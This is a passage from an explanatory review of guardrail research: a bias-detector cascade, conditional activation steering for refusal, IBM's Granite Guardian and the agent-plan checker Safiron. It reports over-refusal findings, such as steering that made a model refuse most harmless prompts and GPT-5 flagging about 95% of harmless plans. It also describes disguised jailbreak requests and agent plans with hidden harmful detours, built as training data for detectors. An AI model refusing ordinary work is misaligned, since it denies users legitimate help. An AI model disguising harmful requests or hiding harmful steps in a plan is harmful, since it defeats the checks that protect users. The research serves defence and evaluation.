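The extra misses occur because the cascade passes a text as soon as either detector clears it, and the two detectors mostly missed different harmful texts. Only about 39 of the 5,198 escaped both. An operator who worries more about missed harm than about false alarms would do better with the use-mention detector alone.

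Synthetic data helped even in small amounts. A use-mention detector trained on 1,050 synthetic texts had an average error of 26.3%, which fell to 20.4% with about 190,000 texts. When the team instead added a similarly small batch of synthetic texts to the human-curated data and trained one model on the combined set, the error was still 37.3%. They didn't report results for a model trained on the human-curated data plus the full synthetic set, which would have been the obvious comparison for the cascade.

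Nagireddy and colleagues describe their method as competitive while using a fraction of the computing power. The claim about computing power is plausible, since the cascade has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Llama-Guard, though the paper gives only rough running times. The accuracy claim is much weaker, because Llama-Guard raised fewer false alarms and missed less harm, making 765 errors in total against the cascade's 2,131. The team emphasises that its detectors missed less harm than Llama-Guard-2, which is true on this test, but on a smaller test of 180 texts from Gligorić and colleagues' study, the cascade missed 33.33% of the harmful texts and Llama-Guard-2 missed 26.67%.

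On the smaller test, GPT-4's average error was 14.44%, compared with 28.89% for the use-mention detector and 32.78% for the cascade. The paper describes the cascade as comparable to some of the largest models, but an error rate more than twice GPT-4's doesn't support that. The team planned to try sending only uncertain cases to Llama-Guard. This seems a better use of a cascade, because the small model would handle the easy texts and a much more accurate one would decide the hard ones.

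### Later work on detecting bias

Granite Guardian, which Padhi and colleagues trained to detect social bias among other harms, also used a mixture of human and synthetic data. Newer guardrails may still flag prompts for their words rather than their meaning. When Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran the 10,360 SocialStigmaQA prompts through Llama Guard 3, it flagged 7.6% as harmful but only 44 prompts as hate. It classified a prompt with the stigma "having sex for money" as a sex-related crime, even though the question was about something else.

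Gueorguieva and Caliskan seem too harsh in treating the low number of hate flags as a failure to recognise prompts designed to elicit bias. A doctor who asks whether to refuse a patient hasn't asserted a stereotype, and a guardrail that flagged every such question would repeat the original detector's mistake. Missing a biased answer is more serious. In *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups*, Dutta, Magu and colleagues (2026) found that widely used moderation tools often miss subtly discriminatory replies about people with mental health conditions.

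## Conditional steering and the Granite Guardian models

The cascade checked a chatbot's text from outside the model. In 2024, Nagireddy also worked on a method for controlling a model from within and on Granite Guardian, a larger guardrail that covers many risks besides social bias. A guardrail for AI agents followed in 2025.

### Conditional activation steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Activation steering adds a vector, another list of the same length, to the hidden state while the model runs. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it, but normally for every prompt. For example, a refusal vector made the small model Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B refuse every harmful test prompt and 96.4% of the harmless ones.

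Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made the steering depend on the prompt. Nagireddy is sixth of the seven authors. Their method, CAST, uses a behaviour vector, which makes the model refuse, and a condition vector, which marks the type of prompt to refuse. The team extracted both from contrasting examples:

1. For the behaviour vector, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a helpful reply ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. They recorded the average hidden state over each opening.
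2. For the condition vector, they paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with random harmless instructions, and averaged the hidden state over the whole prompt.
3. At each layer, they subtracted the overall average and took the direction along which the examples varied most. This gives a useful vector if the contrast between the two groups is the biggest difference among the examples.

The steered hidden state h′ is then:

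h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here h is the original hidden state, c the condition vector, v the behaviour vector and α the steering strength. The term proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between that part and h. The function f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0). The part of h along c is (3, 0), and the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, f is 1 and refusal switches on. If v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the new state is (3, 6). With a threshold of 0.7, the state would stay at (3, 4). A state of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, because the formula measures how much of the state lies along the condition vector's line, regardless of direction.

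CAST makes this check once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector for every word of the reply.

### How well conditional steering works

The team tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. None of the models in the study was an IBM Granite model. Results for five of them show the range:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and with CAST | Harmless prompts refused, before and with CAST |
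|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 6.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2% → 69.8% | 0.6% → 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7% → 86.7% | 3.0% → 3.2% |

With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 375 harmful prompts instead of 87, but also refused seven more harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. CAST therefore brought some weakly protected models up to a normal level of caution. It added much less to the larger Qwen model, which already refused most harmful prompts.

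However, this was a fairly easy test of the trigger. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless examples used to build the condition vector. The harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, and the harmful examples used to build the vector were modelled on prompts from that dataset. The trigger could therefore have done well partly by detecting the style of each dataset.

A test on other material suggests that this is a real weakness. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran CAST's search procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, and it chose layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. With those settings, many harmless mathematics questions from two standard collections fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. Kwon and colleagues were proposing a rival trigger, so they had a reason to look for faults, but the result is to be expected from a condition vector built on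 a narrow set of examples. Adding mathematics to the harmless examples might help, though another unfamiliar topic could cause the same problem.

They also found that existing steering methods often produce short stock refusals, with no explanation or safer alternative.

Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings. For Hermes 2 Pro, useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1, while for Zephyr Beta the harmfulness condition worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. The direction of the comparison can also change. In Hermes 2 Pro, harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones, so the team switched refusal on when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. An automatic search finds the layer, threshold and direction for the condition, but the team chose the refusal vector's strength and layers by hand.

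CAST can also enforce narrower rules. An operator can combine conditions, so that the model refuses both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse the comparison, so that it refuses everything outside one subject. The reversed rule generalized to four kinds of prompt that the team had not used to build the vectors, including gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others, as hate speech was, and less well for legal opinions. This limit matters in practice because a company is much more likely to want an assistant restricted to legal questions than one restricted to hate speech.

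### From small detectors to Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian grew out of IBM's earlier work on small classifiers, which *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2024) describes. Nagireddy is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. He is listed 25th of 38 because the authors are in alphabetical order.

The team built a separate detector for each harm, such as explicit hate, implicit hate and stigma. They searched for an efficient design and arrived at detectors with about 30 million parameters, which kept 95% of the accuracy of a BERT-sized model and ran seven times faster on an ordinary processor. IBM used the explicit-hate detector to filter the training data for its Granite language models, and deployed several of the detectors in an internal prompting tool with more than 25,000 users.

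Those users exposed the false alarms that led to the cascade. Achintalwar and colleagues found that several of their detectors were overconfident. One remedy was to let the implicit-hate detector abstain when a text fitted both labels. This raised its F1 score by 3% on the texts it judged, but a person or another system still has to judge the rest. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

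Granite Guardian replaced this collection with one larger model in two sizes, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Nagireddy is its second author. It checks three groups of risks:

- **Harmful content:** social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behaviour, plus a general category of harm. It can look for these in prompts and replies.
- **Jailbreak attempts:** prompts written to manipulate a model into giving harmful output.
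- **Failures in document-based question answering:** retrieved text that has nothing to do with the question, answers that the text doesn't support, and answers that miss the question.

In one example of an unsupported answer, a document lists a film's first showing as July 1964 and its presenter's birth date as December 1922, but the answer gives the birth date as the date of the showing. Every detail in the answer comes from the document, so a check that only looked for matching words could miss the error.

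Each request to Granite Guardian includes the text and a definition of the risk, and the model has to answer "Yes" or "No". An operator can therefore write a new definition without training a new detector, although Padhi and colleagues warn that custom definitions need testing. To get a probability, the software adds up the model's probabilities for variants of "Yes" among the 20 likeliest next tokens, and does the same for "No":

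P(risk) = S_yes / (S_yes + S_no)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.2, the risk is (0.5 + 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.75. The operator chooses the risk level at which to block the text.

### Training and test results

The team trained Granite Guardian by fine-tuning IBM's Granite 3.0 models on labelled examples. Three people labelled each of 7,000 prompt-reply pairs, with prompts drawn from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. A second batch focused on 1,000 examples for which an early version of the model had made uncertain predictions. All 18 annotators whose details the report gives lived in the United States, and the team trained and tested the model in English.

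Synthetic data filled the gaps. Mixtral models generated harmful requests and then disguised them using 24 strategies, such as splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces. They also generated harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. These harmless requests address much the same weakness as the cascade's paired statements.

Padhi and colleagues compared the models with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on a pool of public benchmarks. AUC, their main measure, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures and the benchmarks' 6,706 harmless and 4,641 harmful texts.

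| Model | AUC | Harmful texts caught | Alarms that were correct | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 73.5% | 78.1% | about 14% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 74.7% | 61.4% | about 33% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 62.7% | 85.2% | about 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 60.7% | 85.7% | about 7% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 29.5% | 84.9% | about 4% |

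The larger Granite model had the best AUC and caught more harmful texts than competing models from Meta and Google, but at the standard threshold it also flagged about twice as many harmless texts as Llama Guard. With a stricter threshold that lowered the false positive rate to about 10%, it still caught 68% of the harmful texts. At those rates, in an application with 1,000 harmless messages and 20 harmful ones, it would wrongly flag about 100 harmless messages and catch about 14 harmful ones. Everyday messages are probably easier to judge than benchmark texts, so the ratio of false alarms to correct detections should be lower in practice.

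The comparison with ShieldGemma is also uneven, because the team ran ShieldGemma with only its "Dangerous Content" policy but scored it on every kind of harm.

Granite Guardian's lead over Llama Guard may partly reflect test prompts that resemble its training data. The 8B model had the highest F1 score on four of the eight datasets for which the paper gives separate results. Three of those four take at least some of their prompts, directly or through another dataset, from HH-RLHF, the source of Granite Guardian's human-labelled training prompts. On the OpenAI moderation set and the three XSTest sets, at least one Llama Guard model did better. The shared source makes the pooled score a weaker guide to performance on new kinds of text, though it doesn't mean that test examples leaked into the training data.

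In detecting unsupported answers, the 8B Granite Guardian model had an average AUC of 0.854 across nine datasets, second to 0.873 for MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. WeCheck, another specialised model, scored 0.850 with 0.4 billion parameters. Granite Guardian is therefore convenient for running several checks with one model, but a much smaller model could handle this check alone.

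The evaluation focused on general harm and unsupported answers, and didn't score most other risks separately, including social bias. With the jailbreak definition, the model caught every jailbreak prompt in one dataset, but that result alone doesn't show how many harmless prompts it would flag.

### Later versions

Granite Guardian 3.3 was the latest release as of October 2025, according to *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025). It added a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, and a check for tool calls that a model made up. Newer versions may well have appeared since.

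Huang and colleagues also report that Granite Guardian ranked first on GuardBench, a benchmark for guardrail models, and that version 3.3 ranked in the top three on LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether documents support a model's claims. Outside researchers created both benchmarks, so these results are more persuasive than IBM's own comparison. But five of the people reporting the rankings, including Nagireddy, worked on Granite Guardian, and a high rank is weak evidence about how often a model will raise false alarms in a particular product.

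### Checking an agent's plan before it acts

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to search files or send email. A guardrail that checks only the agent's final message may be too late, because the agent may already have deleted the files. Huang and colleagues built Safiron, a guardrail that checks the agent's planned actions before any of them run. Nagireddy is fifth of the paper's 14 authors.

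An adapter first converts the plan into a standard format, since agent systems write plans in different ways. Safiron then labels the plan harmless or risky, names the type of risk and gives a short explanation. It is based on Ministral 8B, an open model from the French company Mistral.

Real examples of dangerous plans are scarce, so the team built a generator called AuraGen:

1. A model receives a description of a setting and its tools, and writes a user's request and a harmless plan.
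2. A model inserts a chosen risk. It may change one action, replace several in a row, divert the plan to a harmful ending, or add a harmful detour that returns to the original last step.
3. Another model scores the result for qualities such as consistency and realism, and a filter discards poor examples.

The detour is the hardest case for a simple check to catch, because the plan still appears to finish the user's task. AuraGen produced about 20,000 examples. The mix of examples mattered more than the number. Changing the mix from three harmless examples per harmful one to four harmful examples per harmless one raised detection of harmful plans by 15 to 20 percentage points, while increasing the data from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only two to five points.

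After this fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Safiron received a full point for a correct judgement and half a point if it recognised a risky plan but named the wrong type of risk.

The main test used 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans that human reviewers had approved. Safiron classified 94.9% of the plans correctly, compared with 65.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate general-purpose model, and 42.5% for GPT-5. Safiron caught 97.3% of the risky plans and correctly named the risk in 64.6% of those it caught.

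Those low scores reflect the models' threshold for flagging a plan more than their ability to understand one. Calling every plan harmless would have been right 59.9% of the time. GPT-5 caught 99.0% of the risky plans, so its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones, compared with about 7% for Safiron. GPT-5 evidently used a much broader definition of risk than the benchmark did, whereas Safiron had been trained on thousands of examples made with the same four kinds of inserted risk. Clearer instructions might have narrowed the gap considerably.

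The benchmark was also less strictly held out from training than Huang and colleagues say, because they trained one filter for AuraGen's examples on reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep.

A smaller test is more reassuring because people designed the risks. Two experts edited harmless plans by hand to make them dangerous, and the team tested the guardrail on 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans in each of two multi-agent systems. With the adapter, accuracy was above 90%, though lower than on the main benchmark. The samples are too small for a precise estimate.

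Other researchers have begun to use the work. *DRAFT* (2026) describes AuraGen's data as a resource for agent safety, and *HASTE* (2026) compares its own method with other defences, including Safiron.

### Guardrails outside the model and steering inside it

The choice between a guardrail and steering often depends on access to the model. CAST has to read and change hidden states while the model runs, which a company using someone else's model over the internet usually can't do. A guardrail needs only the text. Another reason for an external check, according to Achintalwar and colleagues, is that fine-tuning a model can damage its built-in safety training. A separate guardrail keeps working when the chatbot changes, but a steering vector and its threshold are specific to one model, so an operator would have to test them again after any retraining.

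Where access isn't a problem, steering takes less computation. It needs one similarity check and some additions on top of the work the model is already doing, and most of the CAST experiments take less than an hour to reproduce. Granite Guardian 8B has to read every text it checks and may need a separate call for each risk, which adds substantial computation for a chatbot of similar size. The 30-million-parameter detectors avoid most of this, but they cover one harm each and produced many false alarms.

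CAST checks only the prompt, so it cannot catch a biased or invented answer to a harmless question. Granite Guardian can check the answer itself, and Safiron can check a plan that becomes dangerous partway through.

Steering can also fail after its trigger has worked. Even when the team applied the refusal vector to every prompt, Danube 3 Chat answered 23% of the harmful ones. An application that blocks whatever its guardrail flags doesn't rely on the chatbot to refuse, although it still depends on the guardrail's accuracy. An operator with full access could use both, with steering to stop obvious requests using little computation and a guardrail to check the remaining replies.
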